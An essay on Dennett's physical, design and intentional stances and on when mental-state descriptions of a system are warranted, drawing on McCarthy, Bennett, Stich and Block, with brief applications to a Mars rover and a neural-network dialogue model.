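# Physical, design and mental-state descriptions of a system, and how to choose between them

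## Three ways to describe one system

People can predict what a machine, an animal or another person will do in three broad ways. They can reason from its material state and the laws of nature. They can reason from what its parts are for, assuming the parts work. Or they can ascribe beliefs and goals to it and work out what it would be sensible for it to do given those beliefs and goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished these in *Intentional Systems* (1971) as the physical, design and intentional stances. A stance is a strategy for prediction, and using one produces a physical, design or intentional description of the system.

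The same computer can be described in all three ways, so the distinction does not sort things into kinds. For Dennett, a thing counts as an intentional system only in relation to somebody who is trying to explain or predict its behaviour. "Intentional" means "on purpose" in everyday speech, but in philosophy, as Bridewell (2022) points out in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, it refers to the fact that mental states are about something. For example, someone may believe that it is raining or hope that it will stop.

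### The chess computer

Dennett's example is a chess-playing computer, seen from the chair of an opponent who wants to know its next move.

The opponent could, in principle, predict the machine's reply using physics alone. He would establish the state of every component, add the energy that enters the machine when he types his own move, and apply the laws of nature step by step until the printer types the reply. A physical description needs a vast amount of information but assumes only that the predictor has the state and the laws right. Dennett, writing in 1971, thought this would work because quantum uncertainties in a digital machine cancel out instead of accumulating. He also thought it would be pointless, because there would be too many variables for any calculator to handle, so physical predictions usually fail because nobody can finish them. Physical descriptions are most useful for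 breakdowns that one obvious fact can explain, such as a loss of power or flood water in the machine. Only a physical description can predict a malfunction, unless somebody designed the machine to malfunction.

A design description leaves out what the system is made of. The predictor divides the machine into parts that each have a task, assumes that each part performs its task, and works out what the whole will do. He can predict the chess computer's reply by following the program's instructions for the move just played. He chooses how finely to divide the machine, so the smallest parts may be strategy-generators and consequence-testers, multipliers and dividers, or transistors and switches. He needs to know what the parts do, which a picture of them would not show. Dennett's later essay *True Believers* (1981) gives the example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can tell from its face when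 it will ring, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. If the clock is pumped full of liquid helium, the predictor can no longer rely on its face and has to go back to physics. In this report, a description's working range is the set of conditions under which its assumptions hold. For the clock's design description, that range includes sitting on a bedside table but not being filled with liquid helium.

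By 1971 the best chess programs had, in Dennett's judgement, outgrown both methods. Their own designers could no longer predict them from the program. But an opponent can still ask what the best move would be and expect the machine to find it. *True Believers* sets out the procedure in general terms, and with one of its own examples filled in it runs as follows:

1. Treat the computer as a rational agent.
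2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. It ought to know where all the pieces stand, and also that taking the opponent's knight opens a line of play in which it loses a rook.
3. Work out which goals it ought to have, on the same grounds. It wants checkmate above all, and for the sake of that it wants to keep its rook.
4. Derive what an agent with those beliefs and goals would do. It will leave the knight alone.

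The mental-state model consists of the particular beliefs and goals supplied in the second and third steps. The whole procedure is the intentional description, and it can stay the same when one mental-state model replaces another.

Dennett's rule for filling in the beliefs in the model is to ascribe all the truths that bear on the system's interests and that its experience has made available to it. This ascribes slightly too many beliefs, since everyone forgets things, and it leaves out false beliefs, which need a separate explanation. For example, Smith wrongly believes that the shop is open because he rightly believes that Jones told him so and that Jones is usually reliable. His list of goals for people begins with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and extends to whatever they believe to be a means to these. Speech allows far more specific ascriptions, since nobody could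 credit a silent creature with a desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette. But it also distorts them, because a speaker often has to say something more definite than anything he had in mind, and the listener then ascribes that more definite belief or desire to him.

Intentional predictions can go wrong in more ways than physical or design predictions. The predictor may be wrong about the machine's goals or information. Even if he is right about both, they may not single out one best move, or he may be a worse chess player than the machine and miss the move it will find. An intentional prediction also assumes that the machine works as designed and that the design is good, so it will fail where the program plays the endgame badly, even if no part has broken.

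### What a higher description saves, and what it takes on trust

Each step from a physical to a design to an intentional description requires less information but more assumptions. A physical description requires the state of every component, a design description the functions of the parts, and an intentional description the rules, the position and a ranking of goals. A blown fuse invalidates a design prediction and also an intentional one, because the assumption that the computer plays well depends on the assumption that its parts work. *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues, 2010) describes how people move from physics to design to intentions for efficiency, and back down when they need accuracy. In Dennett's example of the chess computer, its opponent adopts the intentional stance, its redesigner the design stance and its repairman the physical stance, with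 no inconsistency between them.

Describing a toaster in terms of mental states adds little. As Bridewell observes, a user puts the bread in, presses the lever and waits, and this description leaves out nothing the user needs. He contrasts this with the match between the Go champion Lee Se-dol and the program AlphaGo. Lee could not predict AlphaGo's moves from its implementation. He could only ask what a rational player who wanted to win would do, and this method did not depend on whether anything inside AlphaGo had the structure of a belief.

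Observers usually abandon an intentional description gradually. When somebody behaves unexpectedly, they first revise their assumptions about what he knew (he must not have heard) or how he ranks his goals, and they question his rationality only when those revisions fail to explain what he did. Dennett imagines a creature that reasons from "if A then B" and "A" to "B" about some subjects and not about others. An observer could still predict its behavior by replacing the general rule with a separate rule for each subject on which the creature follows it. But every such exception makes the description more cumbersome, and an observer who has listed enough of them has switched to a design description, because he is predicting from how the creature happens to work and no longer from its rationality.

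Mental-state descriptions have a further drawback, which concerns explanation more than prediction. Dennett imagines asking a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is. More than nine hundred will say thirty-five. The prediction is safe, but it relies on the mathematicians being able to get the answer right and wanting to. It would hold equally for any Martians we could converse with, so it doesn't explain how a brain, human or Martian, multiplies. Dennett compares using beliefs, messages and commands in a theory to taking out a loan of intelligence. The theorist has assumed something that can understand the message, and has to repay the loan later by showing how parts without understanding do the job.

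### Mechanisms

What philosophers of science call a mechanistic explanation describes how parts, their activities and their arrangement produce a behaviour. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about mechanisms*, analysed mechanisms as entities and activities whose organisation brings about regular changes. The minimal definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) is looser. It includes mechanisms that work only once, and it does not require a mechanism to perform a function, as some earlier definitions did. The greenhouse effect is a mechanism in this looser sense, although it has no function. Sunlight passes through the atmosphere, the warmed Earth radiates in the infrared, and certain gases absorb that radiation and hold the heat in.

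A mechanistic explanation can thus use physical terms, design terms or both. The account of the greenhouse effect uses only physical terms. An account of an alarm clock that traces the motion from the gear train to the trip lever to the hammer is just as mechanistic, but it uses design terms, since it identifies each part by its contribution to the ringing. An account of why the clock failed in the helium will probably use both: the oil froze, so the train that ought to release the hammer could not turn. Not every design description explains mechanically, though. "It rings at the time on the dial" is a good design prediction that leaves out the clock's insides. Philosophers of mechanism call such a model purely phenomenal, because it gives inputs and outputs without the causal structure between them.

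Mechanisms also nest inside one another. A neuron's firing is one activity in an explanation of memory, but it can itself be explained by the workings of ion channels. Reasons are not a level in this nesting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a logical relation makes something a reason, whereas a mechanism consists of causal relations, although some mechanism must realise any actual piece of reasoning. "It left the knight alone because it would have lost a rook" gives the chess computer's reason, while a description of the search routine that found the loss gives the mechanism, and both can be true.

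### Two meanings of "design"

So far "design" has covered two ideas, and Vermaas and colleagues show that Dennett moves between them. On the weaker reading, the predictor assigns functions to parts relative to some purpose, without referring to a designer. On the stronger reading, the predictor supposes that somebody gave the parts those functions, and so has to consider what that person believed and wanted.

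Engineers use both readings. An engineer who says what an electric buzzer is for is referring to its designers' intention that it make a sound. But after an explosion in a gas tank, an investigator may report that a switch functioned as a detonator by giving off a spark, without implying that anyone intended it to. Occasionally the two readings give different answers about the same object. Vermaas and colleagues take an example from Krist Vaesen and Melissa van Amerongen about some Babylonian vessels with iron and copper parts. Judged by what they would be good at, the vessels look like batteries. A rival hypothesis is that they were containers for sacred scrolls, and that their makers included the metal because they believed it gave protection against divine terror. Nobody could arrive at that hypothesis by thinking only about the vessels' performance and not about the Babylonians.

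The ambiguity matters for the order of the descriptions. A design description assumes less than an intentional one on the weaker reading, as a middle step should, but more on the stronger reading, which adds a second, rational agent behind the object. Matthew Ratcliffe and Jerry Fodor hold that the weaker reading is not really available, because the notion of design presupposes a designer. I think the switch in the gas tank is enough to answer them for the purposes of prediction, because the investigator's claim about function is clear and useful without mentioning a designer.

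Living things have functions on the weaker reading. Dennett includes hearts, kidneys and stamens among the things a design description can predict. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1990), in *Taking the Design Stance to Language and Intentionality*, also expects the approach to work for artefacts and the products of natural selection. Dennett often speaks of Mother Nature as the designer, but Vermaas and colleagues remark that someone making a prediction need not assume a designer. It is enough that the heart pumps and that the pumping keeps the animal alive.

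### A rover and a dialogue model

A planetary rover is a vehicle that carries instruments across the surface of another world. NASA's Mars rovers Curiosity and Perseverance each have six wheels with a motor apiece, a jointed suspension, a generator that turns heat from decaying plutonium into electricity, batteries, heaters, cameras, an arm with tools, radio antennas and a computer. A radio signal takes between about three and twenty-two minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth can steer a rover in real time. Instead, a team studies the latest images and readings, agrees on a plan and transmits a list of commands, typically for a Martian day or more at a time. The rover carries them out and sends back its data, mostly through spacecraft in orbit. Some commands specify each movement. Others give only a destination, and software on board maps the ground from pairs of images and picks a path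 around the obstacles. Engineers chose nearly every part of the rover for a purpose and wrote that purpose down, so the two readings of "design" seldom differ.

A dialogue model is a language model trained to answer in conversation. Its developers start with an artificial neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers (the parameters) that turn text into a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. They train the network on an enormous quantity of text. At each point in the text, an algorithm shifts the parameters slightly to make the actual next word more probable, which reduces the negative logarithm of that word's probability. The developers then train the network further as an assistant, commonly first on sample conversations and then by rewarding the answers that human raters or automatic checks prefer. To reply, the network produces one word or piece of a word,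 adds it to the text and runs again until the reply is complete. The persona, the character whose replies appear on the screen, is distinct from the network that produces them.

Nobody specified the parts of such a network one by one. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) states that neural networks are grown rather than built, so researchers typically do not know how their own models perform a task. The developers did choose the architecture, the training text and the rewards, and they had a view about how the assistant ought to behave. The stronger reading of "design" can therefore apply to the system as a whole, but not to a given neuron, because nobody intended that neuron to do anything in particular.

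On the weaker reading, a trained network can still have a design, but someone has to discover it after the fact. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), researchers can take the network apart and look for the function of each piece, or they can start from a concept the network might use and look for the pieces that correspond to it. Neither approach is straightforward. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note that obvious components, such as individual neurons, often have no clear function. Methods that look for less obvious components can return a coarser or finer set depending on the experimenter's settings. Many researchers treat this as a sign that they haven't yet found the true decomposition. Williams and colleagues doubt that there must be one, and would judge a decomposition by how well it supports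 causal understanding, prediction and intervention (deliberately changing one variable to see or bring about a change in another).

This position is reasonable, and it fits the idea that functions are relative to a purpose. But it makes a design description of a network weaker than one of a rover. An engineer can check a rover's wheel motor against its specification, whereas a component produced by training has no specification. For that component, "working as it should" can only mean working as it did in the cases researchers have examined, and they have to find the limits of its working range by experiment.

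### Anthropomorphism and consciousness

People compare talking systems to humans in many ways, and it is easy to mistake an intentional description for one of these comparisons. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) defines anthropomorphism as attributing human-like properties, including intentions, emotions and social capacities, to non-human things. Slight cues can prompt this. Viewers of an animation by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel saw pursuit, fear and escape in the movements of triangles and circles, and users of the early chatbot ELIZA credited it with understanding and empathy because of superficial verbal cues.

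An intentional description borrows much less from the human case. Dennett imagines a distant planet whose inhabitants move about, multiply and respond to their surroundings but may otherwise be as unlike people as we like. An observer could work out what these creatures need and what they can detect, and predict their behavior from that, without supposing that they share any human pleasure or outlook. The observer would carry over only the categories of rationality, perception and action, which Dennett calls a "conceptually innocent" kind of anthropomorphizing. But it is easy to slip back into anthropomorphism in the wider sense, for example by ascribing typical human goals such as survival and comfort to a chess computer, whose purpose supplies only the goals of checkmate and the means to it.

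Dennett's papers differ in emphasis on how much an intentional description implies about whether a system really has beliefs. In 1971 he set aside the question of whether the chess computer really has them, since the predictions are the same if we call them "belief-analogues". Freire and colleagues likewise present the intentional stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about the nature of the system. In 1981, however, Dennett claimed that any system whose behaviour can be reliably and extensively predicted with this strategy is a believer in the fullest sense. One can use the strategy without accepting that claim, and what evidence would justify attributing beliefs to a system is a separate question.

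Whether a system is conscious is a separate question from whether it has beliefs and goals. Psychologists who study mind perception distinguish agency, which includes planning and self-control, from experience, which includes pain, pleasure and other feelings. Freire and colleagues stress that attributing agency to a system does not commit anyone to attributing experience to it. They cite a 2020 survey in which about 82 per cent of professional philosophers rejected, or leaned against, the view that the AI systems of the time were conscious. The survey predates today's dialogue models, but philosophers in that majority could without contradiction describe a chess program as wanting to capture a bishop. Dennett thought it much easier to decide whether a machine is an intentional system than whether it is conscious. An observer can test the first by checking whether attributing beliefs and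 goals to the machine helps predict what it does. There is still no generally accepted theory of consciousness on which to base a test for the second.

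## When a mental-state description is warranted

Almost any object fits some set of beliefs and goals if the observer is free to choose them, so a good fit is no reason by itself to use an intentional description. The usual defence of these descriptions asks for more than fit. As an argument, it runs:

1. A description of a system is warranted when it lets people predict or explain something about the system that no rival description would let them predict or explain at a bearable cost.
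2. For some systems, only an intentional description does this.
3. So an intentional description of those systems is warranted.

The first premise is the usefulness criterion. "Warranted" means that the description is reasonable to use, which leaves open whether the system really has beliefs and goals. The resources a description requires include information, the time and computation needed to get a prediction from it, and the effort of understanding it. The second premise is a factual claim that may be true of some systems but not others. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of them.

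### Why fit is too cheap

In *True Believers*, Dennett uses the lectern in the room where he was speaking as an example. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, and the lectern does. If accurate prediction were enough to make something an intentional system, the lectern would be one, and so would everything else.

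Dennett replies that the description gives nobody any new predictive power. People already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and they attributed a belief and desire to it that matched. The lectern therefore passes a test of fit but fails the usefulness criterion, because the simpler rule that heavy furniture stays where it is unless something moves it yields the same prediction.

Lightning is a slightly better candidate for a mental-state description. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground, but sometimes gets tricked into taking second-best paths. He said an underground water pump could be protected by making another, better path more obvious to the lightning. The advice is sound, and Dennett grants that the intentional strategy works at least a little here. But a physical description in terms of electrical resistance supports the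 same advice with little extra effort, and an engineer can also use it to work out how thick the conductor should be.

### McCarthy's thermostat

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) says that ascribing a mental quality to a machine is legitimate when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine that it would express about a person. The ascription is useful when it helps someone understand the machine's structure or its past or future behaviour, or helps them repair or improve it.

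McCarthy's simplest example is a thermostat that turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the set temperature, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves it alone. He ascribes to it three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal (that the room should be OK). Under this description, the thermostat has no beliefs about the weather, who won the battle of Waterloo or even whether the heat is on, and it has no beliefs about its own beliefs.

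McCarthy judges a whole set of ascribed beliefs at once instead of one belief at a time. He writes *B*(*s*, *p*) for the claim that the machine believes the sentence *p* when it is in state *s*, and then lists what makes one such *B* better than another. The beliefs should include some obvious consequences of one another, be as consistent as possible, and change in a reasonable way as observations come in. The machine should mostly do what it believes will achieve its goals. McCarthy also prefers economy. Suppose that *B*₂ ascribes every belief that *B*₁ does and some more besides:

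∀*s* ∀*p* (*B*₁(*s*, *p*) → *B*₂(*s*, *p*)), but not conversely.

If *B*₁ accounts for all the same outputs and changes of state, it is the better ascription. A stone neither changes nor behaves, so the best *B* for it contains no beliefs. The same reasoning rules out ascribing beliefs to the lectern.

The thermostat's beliefs do well on this list because they are consistent, come from observation, and lead to action that serves the goal. McCarthy therefore calls the ascription legitimate, though he admits he does so partly to provoke people who regard all such talk as sloppy. He concedes that it is hardly useful, since engineers understand thermostats well without it. He finds some benefit when he considers all possible thermostats together, because the same beliefs fit devices that measure and represent temperature in different ways. But a design description, "it switches the heat on below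 one temperature and off above another", also covers those devices. An ascription can therefore be legitimate without being warranted by the usefulness criterion.

Ascribing beliefs to thermostats was more useful when McCarthy's own heating developed a fault. When it was too hot upstairs, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold, or whether the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Neither thermostat was mistaken. A stuck valve had prevented a controller from turning off the flow of hot water. Thinking about false beliefs gave McCarthy two places to look, but the plumber needed a physical description of the fault.

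Dennett thinks that even three beliefs about the room are too many, because a thermostat has no concept of heat or of a room. The same mechanism, connected to other equipment, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. At most it can believe that some A is too F or too G. Dennett then imagines giving it an eye that can pick out shivering occupants, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg in December is cold, and the ability to choose and buy its own fuel. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs that the same internal organisation could do, and so fewer things that its states could plausibly be about. Dennett sees no particular moment in this series at which the device begins to represent the world.

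### Why chemistry should not always win

Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, wants a rule that keeps thermostats out. He arrives at it by asking why anybody should explain an animal's behaviour by its thoughts and wants. Chemical explanations use principles that apply more widely and go deeper, and in theory they can be more precise, so it seems that they should always win. He considers four answers:

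- Chemistry cannot explain some human movements, and thoughts and wants can.
- People often don't know the chemical explanation and have to make do with the other one.
- The choice needs no justification, because people may look at an animal in whatever way they like.
- An explanation by thoughts and wants groups together episodes that a chemical explanation would leave unconnected.

According to Bennett, nobody today believes that chemistry fails in the way the first answer requires. He thinks Dennett should make the grouping answer his doctrine, but instead sometimes appeals to our ignorance of the chemistry and often sounds as if no justification were needed. Under the resulting rule, which Bennett calls the unity condition, intentional concepts are legitimate only when they unify episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common.

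He illustrates the condition with two animals. The first is a sea creature that, when it detects a certain chemical nearby, moves its tentacles about and then draws them in to its mouth. One kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement, and that link explains the behavior without any need to mention thoughts about food. The second animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells. No single stimulus is present every time, and no single movement follows. The occasions are alike in that the animal can do something that will bring it food, and the movements are alike in that they usually bring it food. Nobody can describe either class without mentioning food, and this entitles the observer to attribute thoughts about food to the animal.

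That first version would be correct only for an animal that never made mistakes, and Bennett thinks the possibility of error is too important to leave out. An animal that catches flies may also snap at a fly-sized piece of bark blowing past. So he amends the condition to require that each occasion resemble, to the animal's senses, occasions on which it really could get food, and that the animal move in a way that would probably get it food on those occasions.

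The same method helps decide which thoughts to ascribe. Suppose a monkey gives a warning cry and its companions climb trees. The monkey may want them to believe that a leopard is nearby, or it may only want them to climb. To support the first, more elaborate ascription, an observer needs cases where the companions could use the information other than by climbing and the monkey still cries.

The unity condition makes the first premise more exact. Bennett accepts that for any single episode, the chemical explanation is deeper, broader and, other things being equal, preferable. The intentional explanation is better for explaining the class of episodes, and for predicting, for example, that the animal will go after that rabbit somehow. A simple thermostat has no such class, because one kind of input always leads to one kind of output. Bennett agrees with Dennett that this is a matter of degree,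 but he points out that some things can still be too low to be on the scale at all.

### Whether any system needs an intentional description

The second premise also requires that the other descriptions fail. They are most likely to succeed for a computer program, because its owner may have the complete listing. Anyone could in principle work out what the program will do by simulating it and its environment, without any concept of belief. McCarthy gives several reasons for ascribing beliefs to it anyway. Its state at a given moment is usually not observable. The simulation may run a billion times too slowly, or nobody may know the starting conditions of the environment. No finite number of simulations will establish a general statement about what the program does. The beliefs may also be easier to understand than the listing and closer to what the designer had in mind, which helps with debugging.

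These reasons vary in strength. McCarthy describes a time-sharing system, which divides one computer among many users. When it refuses to run someone's program, a maintainer might suppose it believes that the user doesn't want to run, has just run, or has used up his quota. The maintainer can test these hypotheses while knowing little about how the system works internally. But a maintainer with good documentation could look up the quota table instead, which would give a design description with reasonable effort. For a system like this, whether the second premise holds depends on the documentation.

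McCarthy's other example makes a stronger case for mental-state descriptions. In the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, each cell of an endless grid is on or off. A cell that is off turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is on stays on if two or three are. These rules are the entire physics of that world, and a large enough pattern of cells can work as a computer. McCarthy imagines robots made of such patterns. Each robot knows the physics completely and has a record of the world's initial state, but it can't predict the other robots by simulation, because the simulation always runs slower than the world. No mathematical shortcut could work for every pattern either, since a robot with such a shortcut could predict its own next action and then do something else. McCarthy claims, without proof, that a robot will have to ascribe beliefs and purposes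 to the others to compete or cooperate successfully.

The example shows that complete knowledge of the physics doesn't make physical prediction practical. It doesn't rule out a good design description, which a robot might get by studying how its neighbours are built. The second premise therefore holds only when nobody has a good design description, or when the description is too long to use. The opponent of Dennett's chess computer was in this position.

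Intentional predictions are also coarser than physical ones. McCarthy notes that a programmer can ignore the circuits, because the values of the program's variables fully determine the outcome. Beliefs and goals do not determine behaviour in this way, even when the underlying mechanism is deterministic. Dennett accepts this and considers it a strength. An observer can't predict a politician's exact words, but may be very confident that he will side with the unions against his party. In chess, many moves are usually legal but perhaps half a dozen have any merit, so an observer who can't predict the exact move can still rule out most of the legal ones.

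### Martians who need only physics

A physical prediction that requires too much computation for one observer may be easy for another. Robert Nozick used this to object to Dennett's view. Suppose Martians arrive who understand us as well as clever engineers understand thermostats. They follow every particle on Wall Street and can predict, days in advance, which ink marks will appear on the tape that records the closing Dow Jones average, without ever needing to treat anybody as having beliefs. It seems to follow that we are believers only for observers with intellects as limited as ours.

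Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something objective. They could predict the exact motions of a stockbroker's fingers on the telephone and the vibrations of his vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. But they would miss that he, or countless other people, could have placed the order with countless other movements without changing what the market did next. Similarly, Dennett says, nobody understands an internal combustion engine without seeing that various devices could do a spark plug's job in the same socket.

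Dennett imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and an Earthling, who listen as Mrs Gardner answers the telephone. Her husband is apparently bringing his boss home within the hour, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction by calculating every physical interaction on the way, including the braking that avoids a collision five miles from the house. To the Martian, the Earthling's success looks like magic. A member of Dennett's audience objected that the Martian could have calculated the Earthling's prediction too, since the Earthling is also made of particles. Dennett agreed, but said the Martian would still be baffled that a mechanism with so little information had produced a true sentence.

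This answers the objection with respect to explanation. The Martians could calculate what would have happened if the broker had moved his fingers in any number of other ways. But to say which variations leave the market undisturbed, they would have to group the movements by what the broker was ordering, which would mean using the intentional description. Nozick is right about prediction, because the Martians can predict without attributing beliefs and we cannot. The usefulness criterion can accept both results, since the regularity exists regardless of the resources that determine whether somebody needs the description. Dennett similarly says that observers are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that its success or failure is an objective fact.

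### People who reason badly

Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, attacks the assumption of rationality. An ideally rational agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs and never believes a contradiction, but people are not like this. An astronaut might send his craft into a spin because he miscalculated the setting by hand, or because he forgot to allow for the gravity of an asteroid he could see through the window. Both explanations are ordinary, but neither could be true of an ideally rational agent.

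Stich disagrees with Dennett's claim that observers explaining a person's mistake question his rationality last, after his information and goals. Stich thinks this order is right only for mistakes that we can't imagine making ourselves. His example of a more familiar mistake is a boy at a lemonade stand who gives him two cents too little in change. Stich assumes that the boy isn't yet good at sums, not that the boy believes quarters are worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him.

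Stich finds two replies in Dennett's work. The "hard line" is that no coherent intentional description exists of someone with contradictory beliefs, so the observer has to use a design or physical description instead. Stich answers that we can coherently describe a man who has miscalculated his bank balance. On the "soft line", the observer starts from an ideal agent, gives it specific defects of memory or reasoning, and finds out by experiment which imperfect agent best predicts what the person does. Dennett was uneasy about this and compared it to adding a rule to chess that counts a game as legal if it has no more than *k* illegal moves. He later accepted that people learn a great deal about one another's lapses from experience, but maintained that they add this knowledge to an underlying framework of rationality.

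Evolution doesn't justify the ideal of rationality either. Dennett explains the success of the intentional strategy by saying that natural selection has designed people to believe what they ought to believe. Stich replies that selection favours beliefs that help an organism survive, whether or not they are true. An animal that falls ill after one meal may do best to treat all similar food as poisonous, although most of it is harmless.

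The objection refutes the hard line, but the argument for intentional descriptions doesn't depend on the hard line. Someone who knows that the boy is bad at sums can predict that he will sometimes give the wrong change but will still hand over the lemonade, because he still believes that the customer has paid and he still wants to sell. The objection does point to extra work for the observer, who has to learn each defect from experience. A mental-state model that includes many such defects may take no less work than a design description.

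Stich's own account drops the ideal of rationality. He argues that when we ascribe a belief to someone, we say they are in a state similar to the one that would lead us to assert the same sentence, and that the similarity depends partly on which inferences the state takes part in. This explains why beliefs are hard to ascribe to someone who makes bizarre mistakes but not to someone who makes familiar ones. It also means that a reasoner whose inferences are very unlike ours is hard to describe, however good those inferences are, whereas Dennett treats a flawless reasoner as the ideal case.

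### Good conversation from a table

Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, which imitated a psychiatrist, picked out keywords and ranked them. "Father" ranked above "everybody", so if a user typed that his father was afraid of everybody, the program gave one of its stock replies about fathers. The usefulness criterion is easy to apply to ELIZA, because the list of keywords lets anyone predict its replies better than they could by asking what a psychiatrist would think.

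In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block defends psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. He argues against defining intelligence as the disposition to give sensible verbal responses to any sequence of verbal stimuli, and describes a machine that no conversation could reveal to be unintelligent.

The machine works from a table of conversations. A conversation of limited length can go in only finitely many ways, so programmers could in principle list every conversation in which the machine's side is sensible. The judge types a first remark. The machine searches the table for a conversation that begins with that remark and types the next line of it. When the judge answers, the machine searches for a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on until time runs out. Its replies are sensible whatever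 the judge says. But the programmers did all the thinking when they wrote the table, and Block concludes that the machine isn't intelligent.

Block allows that a machine could be intelligent without thinking as people do. He imagines Martians whose psychology differs from ours as one engineering solution differs from another. Humans might, for example, draw inferences directly from sentences of their language, while Martians first translate them into a logical notation. He says it would be chauvinism to call the Martians unintelligent for that reason. Psychologism excludes only some kinds of processing, such as looking up a stored answer.

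*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. If that is right, the example doesn't show that psychology has to study internal processes.

Such a table would also be too large to build. If each word of a conversation had only ten sensible continuations, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ conversations of a hundred words, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. This doesn't undermine Block's argument, which only requires the machine to be conceivable. But anyone describing a real machine can rule out a table of this kind and conclude that the machine produces its answers in some more compact way.

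By the usefulness criterion, a mental-state description of the table is warranted for prediction but not for explanation. A judge who wants to predict the next reply does best to ask what a sensible speaker would say. But in a person, one belief affects many answers. Someone who learns that the shop has closed will change what he says about dinner, parking and tomorrow's errands. Each answer in the table has its own entry, so a programmer who alters one entry changes only one reply in one conversation. Predictive success is therefore poor evidence about what will happen when someone changes the system.

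### Fiction, pattern or inner cause

Philosophers disagree about what a successful ascription of mental states shows, which affects what an observer may do with it. On the most modest view, beliefs are "idealized fictions in an action-predicting, action-explaining calculus", an early description by Dennett that Stich quotes. Dennett illustrates the idea with a woman, Mary, and two robots, Ruth and Sally. Ruth's internal processes model Mary's as closely as you like, while Sally's program produces the same actions with a different computational strategy. An observer can ascribe the same beliefs and desires to all three and predict their actions equally well, although Sally's delays and errors may not match Mary's.

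An observer who takes this view can choose a mental-state model by its predictions alone, and no discovery about the machinery could show that the choice was wrong. But he needs a design description to infer anything about the machinery or to predict Sally's delays.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, takes a position between treating beliefs as fictions and treating them as inner causes. On this account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every element. The example is again from the Game of Life, where a glider is a group of five live cells that reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. The rules mention only single cells and their neighbours, but somebody who recognises a glider can predict that it will be 100 cells further on after 400 steps, provided that nothing gets in its way, without calculating what happens to any individual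 cell. Dennett holds that beliefs are real in the way that gliders are.

The pattern may have exceptions, and more than one pattern may fit the same system. In *True Believers*, Dennett allows that two rival sets of beliefs may fit a person about equally well, and that when someone deceives himself there may be no fact about exactly what he believes. McAllister likewise stresses that empirical data contain many patterns, which raises the question of which ones are real. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how far Dennett's account commits him to realism, and proposes a stricter test, under which a system has a pattern to the extent that a short program can faithfully translate the system's physical states into that pattern. Others have tried to quantify compression itself.

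An observer who takes the pattern view should check that the regularity holds when details change, as well as that the predictions are correct. For example, an order for shares is the same order whichever fingers someone uses to place it. If two mental-state models do equally well, the observer may keep both without assuming that one must be false.

The most demanding view, which Jerry Fodor defends, is that beliefs are inner states that cause behaviour. Fodor holds that the brain has a language of thought. He argues that each belief corresponds to an internal state whose parts roughly match the words of the sentence that expresses it, and that reasoning is a causal process that follows the logical form of these sentences. Stich also counts beliefs as inner causes, but identifies them by their functional role and their similarity to our own beliefs.

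Dennett thinks that some version of the language of thought will probably prove correct, but he separates it from the claim that intentional descriptions capture a real pattern in behaviour, which he considers beyond doubt. The further claim, that a matching pattern in the brain produces the behaviour, needs separate evidence. His best argument for it is that the brain is finite but copes with an almost unlimited range of situations, so it must have a compact, extendable system of representation, and human language is the only model of such a system we have. He says this is a good reason to pursue the hypothesis but does not prove it.

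He also argues against identifying each belief with one kind of inner state. Jacques, a Frenchman, shoots another Frenchman in Trafalgar Square, Sherlock arrests him, Tom reads about it in the *Times* and Boris reads about it in *Pravda*. All four believe that a Frenchman has committed a murder in Trafalgar Square, but their histories and interests differ so much that they can hardly share a single functional state. Stich replies that their states need only be similar enough for the purpose of the conversation. Bennett suggests another option, which is to hold that statements of the form "she believes that it is raining" are perfectly sound while doubting that there are any such things as beliefs.

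If beliefs are inner causes, predictive success is only evidence for them, and examining the system could overturn that evidence. Stich accepts that even people would have no beliefs if the brain turned out to lack the organisation that ordinary talk of beliefs assumes. The advantage of this view is that a correct ascription identifies something an engineer or doctor could change, and implies that the change would show up in many kinds of behaviour at once.

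Stich's best evidence that people want more than a fiction is Dennett's own concession that it would upset our view of certain people as believers and moral agents if they turned out to be organic puppets, remotely controlled by Martians. The puppets would behave exactly as before, and the intentional description would predict their behaviour just as well. Someone who only has to predict what a puppet will do next can therefore keep using that description, but anyone who wants to hold the right party responsible, or to stop the behaviour, needs to know about the Martians.

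## Measuring what a goal-based description adds

By the usefulness criterion, a description is better if it lets people predict more and requires less information. An observer can measure both in bits, then check whether naming a system's goal improves prediction enough to justify the information it requires. A goal-based description, the simplest kind of intentional description, ascribes to the system one goal, a few beliefs about its surroundings and a way of choosing actions.

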